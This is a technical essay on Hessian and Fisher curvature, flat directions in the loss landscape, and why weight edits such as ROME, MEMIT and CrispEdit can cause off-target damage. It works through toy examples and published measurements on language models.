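# Flat directions in the loss landscape and the side effects of editing model weights

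## Weight edits, curvature and why flat directions look safe

Model editing means changing what a trained neural network does by adjusting its weights, the numbers set during training, without repeating the training. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,000 new facts into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. The edited model produced 91.6% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) the new facts called for, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, fell from 77.8% to 4.0%.

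None of the new facts concerned arithmetic, so the collapse is an off-target change, a change in behaviour that the edit was not meant to cause. Many editing methods try to prevent such changes by moving the weights in flat directions, along which the network's average loss hardly changes. How much this protects the network depends on the text, matrix, weight values and step length used to measure flatness.

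### A bowl with two weights

The loss is a number for how badly a network's outputs match the wanted ones, averaged over a set of examples. For a language model it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Take a network with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and suppose that its loss is

L = ½(100w₁² + 0.01w₂²).

The loss L = 50w₁² + 0.005w₂² is a bowl, steep along w₁ and almost level along w₂, with its bottom where both weights are zero. The gradient is the list of slopes, here (100w₁, 0.01w₂), and is zero at the bottom. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the local curvature, or how quickly the slopes change. Here it has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A step of 0.1 from the bottom raises the loss by 0.5 along w₁ but only by 0.00005 along w₂.

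In a real network the steep and level directions seldom line up with single weights, so one needs eigenvectors. An eigenvector of the Hessian H is a direction u with Hu = λu, and the number λ, its eigenvalue, is the curvature along u. The eigenvectors can be chosen at right angles to one another. Any step δ therefore splits into parts c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …, and the curvature contributes

½δᵀHδ = ½(λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …)

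to the change in loss. A direction with a large positive eigenvalue is sharp, and one whose eigenvalue is zero or close to it is flat. Where an eigenvalue is negative the surface bends downwards, and the network is not at a minimum.

### Stand-ins for the Hessian

The full Hessian of a model with eight billion weights would have 64 billion billion entries, so editors work with substitutes.

The first substitute for the Hessian H is the Gauss-Newton matrix G. Because the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, the chain rule splits H into G plus a remainder. G is the average of JᵀH_out J, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and H_out holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. If the outputs were linear in the weights, G would equal H. For the usual losses, H_out has no negative eigenvalues, so G has none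 either. Any negative eigenvalues of H must therefore come from the remainder, which contains the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights.

The Fisher information matrix F is computed from the model's predictions, without using the correct answers. If a small weight change δ turns the output distribution p into q, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is about ½δᵀFδ. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) notes that F and G are the same matrix for a transformer with softmax outputs and cross-entropy loss. A small step in a direction that is flat in this sense barely changes the predicted probabilities on the text used to measure F, whether or not those predictions were good.

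K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes F small enough to store by treating each layer separately and approximating its curvature as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, A and S. A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the layer's input vector, and S is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. The eigenvalues of the product are the eigenvalues of A multiplied by those of S, so a weight direction counts as flat if the layer's inputs rarely point along it or if the output it affects has little influence on the predictions. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, estimated both matrices for a seven-billion-weight model from about 20 million tokens.

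Treating layers separately can introduce large errors. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, multiplied random vectors by the true Hessian of a 0.6-billion-weight Qwen model, and then by a version without the terms that link different layers. The relative error was 0.94, and the cosine between the two results was 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction. The omitted terms don't matter for an edit to a single layer, because if δ is zero outside that layer, only the layer's own block enters δᵀHδ. But editors commonly change five or six layers together, and the omitted terms then contribute to δᵀHδ.

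### What measurements of the Hessian found

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun and Bottou (2016) reported that most eigenvalues clustered around zero, with a few large ones scattered far from it. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) computed exact Hessians for small networks, the first with about 5,000 weights. They trained networks on artificial data with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 classes, and the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes. Adding weights to a network increased only the number of eigenvalues near zero.

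They explain this by counting. With one output per example, G is a sum of N matrices of rank one, where N is the number of examples. If the network has M weights and M is larger than N, at least M − N eigenvalues of G must be exactly zero. Language models typically train on many more tokens than they have weights, and in that case the count doesn't guarantee any zero eigenvalues.

*Empirical Analysis* also dealt with only thousands of weights, and *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) objected that working image classifiers had tens of millions. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, reached that size with the Lanczos method, which needs only products of the Hessian with vectors, not the matrix itself. They found large isolated eigenvalues in classifiers without batch normalisation (a rescaling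 of activations within each training batch) and almost none in classifiers with it. They also argued that the tiny eigenvalues in the bulk together hold a non-trivial share of the Hessian's energy.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) made the best-resolved curvature measurement on a language model in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*. They trained a transformer with 150 million weights, not counting embeddings, on three billion tokens and ran 1,200 Lanczos steps, enough to resolve eigenvalues about a million times smaller than the largest. The spectrum often had a head with about as many eigenvalues as there were tokens in the vocabulary (8,192), mostly from the layer that turns activations into token scores. The rest formed a long tail spread over all types of layer, where the eigenvalues of G shrank almost in inverse proportion to their rank.

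Such a tail consists of small nonzero eigenvalues, although on an ordinary plot it looks like a mass at zero. It matters for editing because it declines so slowly that the small eigenvalues are not negligible as a group. Those ranked from 100,000 to one million add up to about as much curvature as those ranked from one million to ten million. The tail also falls smoothly, with no clear point where "flat" begins, so whoever builds an editor has to choose a threshold. The choice of matrix affects the tail too. H and G agreed well in the head, but in the tail the eigenvalues of H declined more slowly, and H also had negative eigenvalues.

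The smallest eigenvalues have not yet been resolved for the largest models. *HessFormer* (2025) gave a spectrum for a DeepSeek model of 70 billion weights, and Granziol and Juarev gave one for OpenAI's open-weight model of 120 billion, each from about ten Lanczos steps. Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. Ten steps would therefore resolve eigenvalues down to about one hundredth of the largest, which shows the sharp directions but very little about the flat ones.

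### Editing facts, fine-tuning and steering

A fact editor uses a formula to change a few layers. It treats a weight matrix W in a transformer's feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, as a lookup table. The input vector k is the key that identifies a fact, and the output vector carries the answer. The editor computes a change ΔW meant to correct the output for the keys of the new facts and leave it almost unchanged for keys from ordinary text. Averaged over that text, the squared disturbance ‖ΔWk‖² equals the trace of ΔW C ΔWᵀ, where C, the key covariance, is the uncentred average of kkᵀ. C therefore acts as a curvature matrix, and Kwon and colleagues point out that it is K-FAC's input factor A. MEMIT, the editor in the opening case, uses C as a penalty. AlphaEdit confines the change to the approximate null space of C, the directions whose measured eigenvalues fall below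 a chosen threshold. Either method can install all its facts at once or install them one after another on the same model, which is called sequential editing.

Targeted fine-tuning changes a model through many small gradient steps on examples of the wanted behaviour. It needs no keys and can target a style or a refusal as easily as a fact. When Ikram and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct 3,000 facts, the model gave an acceptable answer to 46.8% of the edited questions in a question-answering prompt, and its GSM8K score fell from 73.5% to 50.0%. LoRA, which restricts the change to a matrix of low rank, kept GSM8K at 71.0%, but only 9.1% of the edits succeeded. Restricting the update can protect a model simply because the model learns little, so a preservation score is hard to interpret without the edit score.

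Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations at some layer while the model runs, for instance to make its replies more formal. The stored weights don't change, but adding the same vector at every token position has exactly the same effect as adding it to the layer's bias, the constant term in its output. Steering of this kind is therefore equivalent to a weight edit that changes very few parameters, and the user sets the length of the step by hand.

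### The three editing measures

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Efficacy, which some authors call reliability, is the share of edits that succeed on the prompt used for the edit. Here, success means that the model continues "The Eiffel Tower stands in" with "Rome". Generalisation is the share that succeed on paraphrases of that prompt. Locality, or specificity, is the share of neighbouring facts, such as the location of the Louvre, that remain unchanged.

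Metrics with similar names can score edits differently. One convention counts an edit as successful when the new answer is more probable than the old one. Another, used for the 91.6% above, measures the share of the new answer's tokens that the model ranks first when given the correct preceding tokens. Neither requires the model to write the answer unaided. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, the same OLMo-2 model scored 96.1% by the first convention and 83.0% by the second after 2,000 MEMIT edits.

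Locality, the measure meant to expose damage, detects only some of it. In the Llama experiments, locality was 46.1% after a batch of 1,000 edits and 35.9% after a batch of 2,000, while the GSM8K score fell from 50.8% to 4.0%. The locality prompts test facts of the same kind as the edits, so only a test of arithmetic can show that the model has lost almost all of its arithmetic ability.

### The argument for safety, and its conditions

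The common view is that flat directions are mostly harmless. Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) write in *Position* that "perturbations along flat directions often leave performance unchanged." Just before this, they cite the 2017 and 2019 measurements, which come from small networks and image classifiers.

The reasoning behind it is short. An editor wants to lower the edit loss, the loss on the examples that define the wanted change, and to hold steady the capability loss, the loss on data representing what the model should keep doing. Write L for the capability loss, θ₀ for the weights before the edit and g for the gradient of L there. Then

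L(θ₀ + δ) = L(θ₀) + gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ + higher-order terms.

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient g is zero, so a small weight change δ changes the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian. If δ lies entirely in directions where H has eigenvalue zero, then Hδ = 0 and this estimated change is also zero. A large network has an enormous number of nearly flat directions, so it should be possible to make the edit within them. Ikram and colleagues base their editor, CrispEdit, on this argument.

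There is decent evidence that the quadratic approximation can hold over a useful distance. Meterez and colleagues replaced the real loss with a quadratic built on G, keeping the gradient term, and continued training on it. In the run with batch size 64, starting nine tenths of the way through, the quadratic predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% over a stretch equal to 8.4% of the whole training run. Starting halfway, it failed almost at once. This supports the argument for models late in training, but the test followed the path that training takes and measured the average loss on the training distribution. An edit changes the weights in whatever direction its new facts require, and the concern is its effect on behaviour that may contribute very little to that average.

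The argument holds only under conditions, and each of them is a question to put to a particular editing method.

1. Did the measurement use the right data? H, G and C are averages over reference data, the text that stands in for everything the editor hopes to preserve. The customary choice for C is Wikipedia, which has little in common with worked arithmetic. A direction can be flat on encyclopedia articles and sharp on GSM8K.

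2. Did it use the right point? Language models do not normally finish training at an exact minimum, and the capability data only approximate what they trained on. The gradient term can then outweigh the curvature: with a slope of 0.01 and a curvature of 0.0001 along some direction, a step of length 1 changes the loss by 0.01 through the slope and by 0.00005 through the curvature. CrispEdit replaces the loss difference with a divergence that has no slope at θ₀, which makes the mathematics exact to second order but controls a different quantity. Under sequential editing the point also moves with every edit, and a matrix from before the first one gradually goes out of date.

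3. Is the step short enough? In the two-weight bowl a step of 10 along the level direction costs 0.5, as much as a step of 0.1 along the steep one. That is the mild case, since the bowl has the same curvature everywhere, whereas in a real network the higher-order terms can make a flat direction sharp further along.

4. Are the directions really flat? If an editor treats every eigenvalue below a threshold τ as zero, a step δ can still cost up to ½τ‖δ‖², even when the quadratic formula is exact. An average also conceals rare cases. G is the mean of one non-negative matrix per example, so over 10,000 examples the curvature on a single one can be 10,000 times the average. Merullo and colleagues find something of the sort for memorised text, which is sharp for each passage separately but, because the sharp directions differ between passages, comes out flat in the mean.

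## When a step along a flat direction has large effects

An edit seldom moves the weights along just one flat direction. It can move them along millions at once, and the costs add up.

Suppose that an edit moves the weights by 0.01 along each of 10⁷ directions with a curvature of 10⁻⁴. Each move raises the loss by only ½ × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01² = 5 × 10⁻⁹, but together they raise it by 0.05. Moving by 0.01 along a single sharp direction with a curvature of 10 raises the loss by 0.0005, a hundredth as much. This comparison understates how sensitive the loss is to the sharp direction, because the combined step has a length of about 32 (0.01 × √10⁷) instead of 0.01. But an editing method that checks only whether each direction is flat doesn't limit the combined length.

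*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how fine-tuning weakens safety training, derives how much a step in a random direction is expected to increase the loss. For a model with n weights and a step of length η, the expected increase is η²/(2n) times the trace of the Fisher matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. Many small eigenvalues can therefore contribute more than a few large ones. CrispEdit, by Ikram and colleagues, uses a similar sum to set its threshold. It bars the edit from the sharpest directions, which together hold a chosen fraction of the total curvature, and allows all the others. If that fraction is 0.9, the directions that count as flat still hold a tenth of the curvature. A real edit also isn't random, and it may move further along the more curved of these directions if its new facts require that.

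### A rare task inside an average

Suppose a task makes up one ten-thousandth of the reference data, and its own loss has a curvature of 100 along some direction. If the direction is perfectly flat for everything else, the average curvature is 10⁻⁴ × 100 = 0.01. A step of 0.5 then raises the average loss by ½ × 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.00125, and the task's own loss by ½ × 100 × 0.5² = 12.5. For cross-entropy loss, a rise of 12.5 divides the probability of the correct token by about 270,000. The quadratic approximation is unreliable for such a large change, so the true rise may well differ, but even total failure at the task would barely change the average loss.

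Curvature of exactly zero would be much safer than a small value here. G is an average of matrices without negative eigenvalues, so its curvature along a direction can be exactly zero only if it is zero for every example in the reference data. The editor misses the rare task by rounding 0.01 down to zero, or by using reference data that contain no examples of the task.

### Slopes and curvatures that cancel

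At a minimum the average loss has no slope, but the losses for the individual behaviours that make up the average can each have one. If one behaviour's loss has a slope of 0.5 along some direction and another's has a slope of −0.5, with no curvature in either, their average is flat along that direction. A step of 0.1 still raises the first loss by 0.05 and lowers the second by the same amount. Halving the step only halves the increase in the first loss, whereas for a behaviour at its own optimum it would cut the increase to a quarter.

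Springer and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that, before fine-tuning, the model's answers already follow exactly the distribution that each safety skill requires. Damage to the skill then starts out quadratic in the size of the weight change. They call the assumption idealised and add that their main results hold under weaker conditions. A model that still grants 5% of harmful requests isn't at its optimum for refusing them, so an edit can change that percentage in proportion to the edit's length. The change can go either way, so an edit may also improve refusals by accident.

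CrispEdit measures a divergence between outputs, which removes the slope from the formula, but the model's behaviour can still shift. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request half the time, and an edit lowers this to 40%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions is only 0.02. If the edit lowers the rate to 49% instead, the divergence is 0.0002. A limit on the divergence is therefore looser than it looks, because tightening it a hundredfold reduces the permitted shift only tenfold.

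Curvatures can cancel as well. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, studied the remainder that separates the Hessian H from G. For a squared loss ½(f − y)², where the output f depends on one weight w and y is the target, the second derivative is

(f′)² + (f − y)f″.

The term (f′)² belongs to G, and the remainder (f − y)f″ can be negative enough to cancel it. Take two examples, both with target 1, and let the outputs be

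f₁ = w + ½w² and f₂ = −w + ½w².

At w = 0 both outputs are 0. The second derivative of the loss on each example is 1 − 1 = 0, and the slopes of the two losses, −1 and +1, cancel in the average. The average loss is ½ + w⁴/8, so its gradient and Hessian are both zero at w = 0. A step to w = 0.2 raises the average loss by only 0.0002, but it moves the outputs to 0.22 and −0.18, lowering the loss on one example and raising it on the other by about 0.196 each.

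An editor that used G would have avoided this direction, since G is 1 there. This is a good reason, besides convenience, to prefer G to H. But G can also miss directions in which a step changes the outputs, because it contains only their first derivatives. For example, if an output is w², its first derivative and G are both zero at w = 0, but a step of 2 changes the output by 4.

How much the remainder matters depends on how well the model fits. It is zero where the model matches every training target exactly, and many researchers drop it for that reason. A language model can't match every target, because the same opening words have several possible continuations. The remainder also averages to zero if the targets are sampled from the model's own predictions, so for a language model it reflects the gap between those predictions and real text.

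Dauphin and colleagues found experimental evidence that the remainder is not negligible, though only in training image classifiers. They penalised the size of the gradient, which brings the Hessian into each training update, and compared two activation functions, ReLU and GELU. Without the penalty, both gave 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Strengthening the penalty up to 0.1 improved the GELU networks and made the ReLU networks worse. The second derivative of ReLU is zero wherever it exists, which removes much of the remainder. When the researchers gave ReLU an artificial second derivative and removed GELU's, they found that whether the penalty worked depended on the second derivative.

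### Weights that multiply

Let a and b be weights in consecutive layers, so that the output for an input of 1 is ab. With a target of 0 and a squared loss, L = (ab)². At the origin, all the first and second derivatives are zero, so the null space of the Hessian is the whole plane and every direction counts as flat. Changing either weight alone keeps the loss at zero, however large the change. But moving both to 2 raises the loss to 16, because the loss is zero only on the two axes.

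Sequential editing can cause this problem. Suppose one edit moves a to 3 without changing the loss. The loss is now 9b², which has a curvature of 18 along b. If the next edit relies on the original measurement, it treats b as flat, and moving b by 1 raises the loss by 9. Measuring the curvature again after the first edit would have revealed the problem.

Some flat directions do not have this problem. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) distinguish flatness that comes from a layer's inputs from flatness that comes from its outputs. If a weight change ΔW satisfies ΔWk = 0 for every key k in a dataset, a step of any length along ΔW leaves the layer's output on that dataset unchanged, along with everything computed from it. One could edit several layers this way without the problem that (ab)² causes, because each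 later layer would still receive its old inputs.

When a direction is flat on the output side, a long step along it can still change the final output. The layer may write along a direction to which the output has zero derivative, which makes the Hessian zero too. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. At an input of −1, all its derivatives are zero and adding 0.5 has no effect, but adding 3 produces an output of 2.

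This difference matters when choosing whether to measure flatness with G or with the keys. Ikram and colleagues prove that, for a single layer, any change in the null space of the keys also lies in the null space of G, though the reverse need not hold. They consider G's larger null space an advantage, and it does make edits easier to fit in. But the extra directions come with a guarantee only for short steps. The guarantee for the keys also has a weakness because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, the covariance of real activations never has eigenvalues of exactly zero.

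Higher-order terms can also make a long step raise the loss less than the quadratic formula predicts. In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) observed numerically that the loss near a minimum grows more slowly than a quadratic. They propose that uneven training data are one cause, and they built a two-layer network in which data of different magnitudes produce the effect.

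### Directions that change no output

All of these failures change the model's output on some inputs, but steps along some directions change no output at all. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines a functional symmetry as a transformation of the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every possible input. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. In the standard attention formula, the scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so an invertible matrix applied to one can be undone in the other. The value and output matrices can be changed in the same way. An attention head of dimension 128 in a model 4,096 wide therefore has 2 × 128² = 32,768 symmetry directions among about 2.1 million weights, or 1.6%.

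Directions that change no output are safe but useless for editing, because a step along them cannot install a fact. A gradient step also has no component along them. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves that the gradient of a loss is orthogonal to all of the loss's continuous symmetries. In its measurements on attention, 0.00% of the gradient lay along a true symmetry and 23.80% along a set of related rotations that are not symmetries. The proof applies to the edit loss because that loss depends on the weights only through the outputs. Any flat direction that an edit uses must therefore change the output on some inputs, and the remaining question is which ones.

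A direction can be exactly flat on the reference data, and a step of any length along it can still have large effects on other inputs. Suppose a model has two hidden units whose activations for an input x are x and x², and its output is u₁x + u₂x². If the reference data contain only x = 1, raising u₂ by t and lowering u₁ by t leaves the output on those data unchanged. At x = 3, the same step changes the output by 9t − 3t = 6t.

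Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, build such data-dependent symmetries for two-layer networks in general. If the network has H hidden units and the data contain k inputs, with H larger than k, they pick k units as compensators. The other H − k units can change freely, and adjusting the compensators' outgoing weights keeps the output the same on all k inputs. This requires the compensators' activations on those inputs to form an invertible matrix. With 4,000 hidden units and 1,000 inputs, three quarters of the weights become free. The construction no longer applies once the inputs outnumber the hidden units, which is an argument for large reference sets. Other symmetries may still exist, though, and an automated search by Zhao and colleagues found some in pretrained transformers.

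Bushnaq and colleagues consider new inputs that point in a direction the training data never used. Weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, pushes the weights that act on such a direction towards zero, so the direction has little effect on the network's output. A fact editor that stores new facts in that direction writes large weights there, which removes this protection.

### How rescaling changes measured flatness

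Because of the rescaling symmetry, the flatness of a minimum depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the curvatures within the first layer by α² and multiplies those within the next by α². Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue against the idea that networks in flat minima perform better on new data.

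The loss L = ½(ab − 1)², where the output ab has a target of 1, has Hessian eigenvalues 2 and 0 at a = b = 1. At a = 10 and b = 0.1 the network computes the same function, but the eigenvalues are 100.01 and 0. An editor that treats directions with eigenvalues below 10 as flat would count both directions as flat at the first setting but only one at the second. Dinh and colleagues can make the largest eigenvalue exceed any bound by choosing the rescaling factor α. In deeper networks they can do this to many eigenvalues at once.

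Rescaling causes only a limited problem for editing, because the predicted increase in loss, ½δᵀHδ, is the same in both versions of the network if we rescale the step δ along with the weights. Rescaling does change the ranking of the eigenvalues, the set of directions below a fixed threshold, and the length of the step. An eigenvalue threshold therefore means little without the scale of the weights and a limit on the step's length in the same units.

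The feed-forward blocks of Llama models allow a similar rescaling. Each key is the elementwise product of two projections, one of which has no activation function. Doubling a row of that projection doubles one coordinate of every key, and halving the matching column of the edited matrix cancels the effect. The model's outputs are unchanged, but the diagonal entry of the key covariance C for that coordinate is four times as large, so a fixed cut-off can select a different approximate null space.

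At a minimum of the loss, a smooth, invertible change of coordinates preserves the number of Hessian eigenvalues that are exactly zero. At other points, that number can change. For example, the loss L = w has no curvature in w, but substituting w = v + v² gives it a curvature of 2 in v. The Fisher matrix avoids this particular problem because it uses only first derivatives.

Two settings of the weights can also compute the same function, yet one may need a smaller change than the other before it computes a different function. Zhao and colleagues, in their survey of symmetries, give the example of a neuron ReLU(ax + b) with a = 0. It outputs zero for every input whether b is 0 or −1, but raising b by 0.1 changes the output only if b started at 0. So testing a model's behaviour before an edit cannot show how far the weights can move before that behaviour changes.

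### The local learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with models in which many weight settings give the same function. Its measure of this degeneracy does not rely on the Hessian. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the measure to a single trained network. Around a minimum, let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and a lower value means more degeneracy.

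For L = x², the loss is below ε when x lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so V = 2ε^(1/2) and λ = ½. For L = x⁴, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼. With ε = 0.0001, x can move up to 0.01 from the minimum for x² and up to 0.1 for x⁴.

| Loss | Hessian at the origin | Low-loss volume V(ε) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 2ε^(1/2) | ½ |
| 100x² | 200 | 0.2ε^(1/2) | ½ |
| x⁴ | 0 | 2ε^(1/4) | ¼ |
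| constant | 0 | the whole neighbourhood | 0 |
| (ab)² | zero matrix | proportional to ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) | ½ |

The Hessian is zero both for x⁴ and for a constant loss, but λ differs between them. The value of λ for (ab)² is also sensible, since it equals the value for a² with b free, and only one of the two weights in (ab)² is free at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that λ is half the rank of the Hessian when the loss is locally a sum of squares, and that otherwise half the rank is only a lower bound on λ. Researchers still use the rank by itself. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) adopts it as "an intuitively reasonable measure of effective dimension", although the rank would be zero for both x⁴ and (ab)².

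The coefficient also avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the exponent unchanged, because it multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor. They estimate λ by taking noisy gradient steps around the trained weights, while pulling the weights back towards their starting point, and recording the average rise in loss. Their estimates matched the known values in networks without activation functions, with up to 100 million weights. Nobody knows the true value for an ordinary image classifier, so they compared training runs instead.

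But λ leaves out most of what matters to an editor. It is one number for a whole neighbourhood, so it doesn't identify any safe direction. It also doesn't measure steepness: the rows for x² and 100x² have the same λ, although the same step raises the loss a hundred times as much for 100x². Like the Hessian, λ depends on the data distribution, so a poor choice of reference data affects both.

A further difficulty is that λ is defined in the limit of small ε, while edits take steps of finite size. Bushnaq and colleagues use the example L = c²w² + w⁴ with a small c. Very close to the minimum the quadratic term dominates and λ is ½, while further out the loss behaves like w⁴. If c is 0.01, the quartic term overtakes the quadratic term at w = 0.01. At w = 0.5 the quadratic term is 0.000025 and the quartic term is 0.0625, so for an edit that moves w from 0 to 0.5, λ describes a region far smaller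 than the step.

One proposal is to measure the exponent at a chosen ε instead of in the limit, and to replace the loss with a behavioural loss, the mean squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and those of the original. The original weights always minimise this loss, even if the model has not finished training, and it is zero only if no output on the dataset has changed. How to choose ε is still an open problem. The exponent would also still describe the volume of all nearby weight settings, while an edit produces only one of them. Running the edited model on varied text tests that setting directly.

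## Fact editors that divide by small eigenvalues

ROME and MEMIT, two widely used fact editors, compute their weight changes with C⁻¹, the inverse of the key covariance. An eigenvalue of 0.01 in C becomes 100 in C⁻¹, so both editors can make large changes along directions in which keys from the reference text have only small components.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

Fact editors treat W, the second of the two matrices in a feed-forward block, as a lookup table. The first matrix and an activation function produce the key k, and W turns it into the value Wk. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) chose a layer to edit by adding noise to the subject of a sentence, restoring activations one at a time, and checking how far the probability of the right answer recovered. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the results pointed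 to the middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject.

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) computes a key and a value for each new fact. To make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it computes the key k\* by averaging the activation at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over about 50 short random texts that end with the name. A gradient search, which doesn't change the weights, then finds a value v\* that makes the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a". The residual R = v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the desired output of the weight matrix W and its current output.

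Many weight changes ΔW satisfy ΔWk\* = R. ROME uses the one that disturbs the reference text least, which means the one with the smallest trace of ΔW C ΔWᵀ. With a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, the function to minimise is

½ tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) − Λᵀ(ΔWk\* − R).

Setting its derivative to zero gives ΔW C = Λk\*ᵀ, so ΔW = Λk\*ᵀC⁻¹. Putting this into the constraint gives Λ = R/(k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*), and therefore

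ΔW = R k\*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The denominator is a single number. Any other key k receives

ΔWk = R × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

so the edit pushes every output along the same vector R, and only the amount depends on the key.

### A common key and a rare key

Suppose that keys have two coordinates and that C is diagonal, with entries 100 and 0.01, so the reference text uses the first coordinate far more than the second. If the new fact has the key k\* = (1, 0.1), then C⁻¹k\* = (0.01, 10) and the denominator is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. The edit changes the output for the target key by exactly R. It also changes the output for the common key (1, 0) by (0.01/1.01)R, or about 0.01R, and for the rare key (0, 1) by (10/1.01)R, or about 9.9R.

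If C were the identity matrix, the common key would get a change of 0.99R and the rare key 0.1R. Using C⁻¹ makes the change smaller for the common key and larger for the rare one. On the reference text, this lowers the average squared disturbance from 98‖R‖² to 0.99‖R‖². But it also makes the edit about ten times as long, and text with keys like (0, 1) gets a change almost ten times the size of the intended one.

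ROME protected neighbouring facts in its first tests, which used CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for testing editors. After single edits to GPT-2 XL, the original answer stayed more probable than the new one for 75.4% of neighbouring facts, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning of one layer. But ROME differs from fine-tuning in more than its use of C, so these results support the method as a whole and don't isolate the effect of C⁻¹.

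Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured the fraction of R that reaches another key in Llama-3.1-8B. They took k\* from an English prompt and k from the same fact in another language. The fraction peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu at every layer. When they edited many facts together with MEMIT, the combined unwanted effects on other facts' keys were 4 to 5 times as large as the wanted effects on the edits' own translated keys for German, and 8 to 20 times as large for Hindi and Urdu. All of these keys belonged to edited facts, so the measurements don't cover unrelated text with rare keys, where the two-coordinate example predicts the most damage.

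### Many facts at once

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, doesn't insist that every new fact fits exactly. Let the columns of K be the new keys, and let R now be the matrix of their residuals. MEMIT minimises

λ tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) + ‖ΔWK − R‖²,

where λ, typically 15,000, sets the weight on preserving old outputs. At the minimum, ΔW(λC + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, which gives

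ΔW = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

For a single fact, this is ROME's update multiplied by a/(λ + a), where a = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*. With λ = 1 in the two-coordinate example, the target key receives about 0.5R and the rare key about 5R. Increasing λ weakens the edit, but the rare key still receives almost ten times as much as the target.

MEMIT also spreads its edits over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, it edits six layers. The first supplies a sixth of the wanted change, the second supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the activations after editing each layer.

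Kwon and colleagues show that as λ approaches zero, MEMIT approaches an exact solution for all the facts, R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) uses this solution as an editor called EMMET. The solution requires inverting KᵀC⁻¹K as well as C, which is possible only if the new keys are linearly independent. Even when the inverse exists, two nearly identical keys with different residuals can require a large edit. If the keys differ by δ and the residuals by r, then ΔWδ = r, so the norm of ΔW must be at least ‖r‖/‖δ‖.

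### More reference text and regularisation

Some small eigenvalues of C reflect how the keys are distributed, and others appear only because the reference text is too short. C has no inverse until the text supplies as many linearly independent keys as a key has coordinates (6,400 for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J), by the same counting as for G. MEMIT's developers used about 44 million tokens for each edited layer.

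When the number of keys is just above the minimum, an inverse exists, but the smallest measured eigenvalues are much too low. If N independent, normally distributed keys have d coordinates and the true eigenvalues are all 1, random matrix theory puts the smallest measured eigenvalue near (1 − √(d/N))², which is 0.09 for N = 2d and 0.47 for N = 10d. Dividing by 0.09 instead of 1 makes that direction seem more than ten times rarer than it is.

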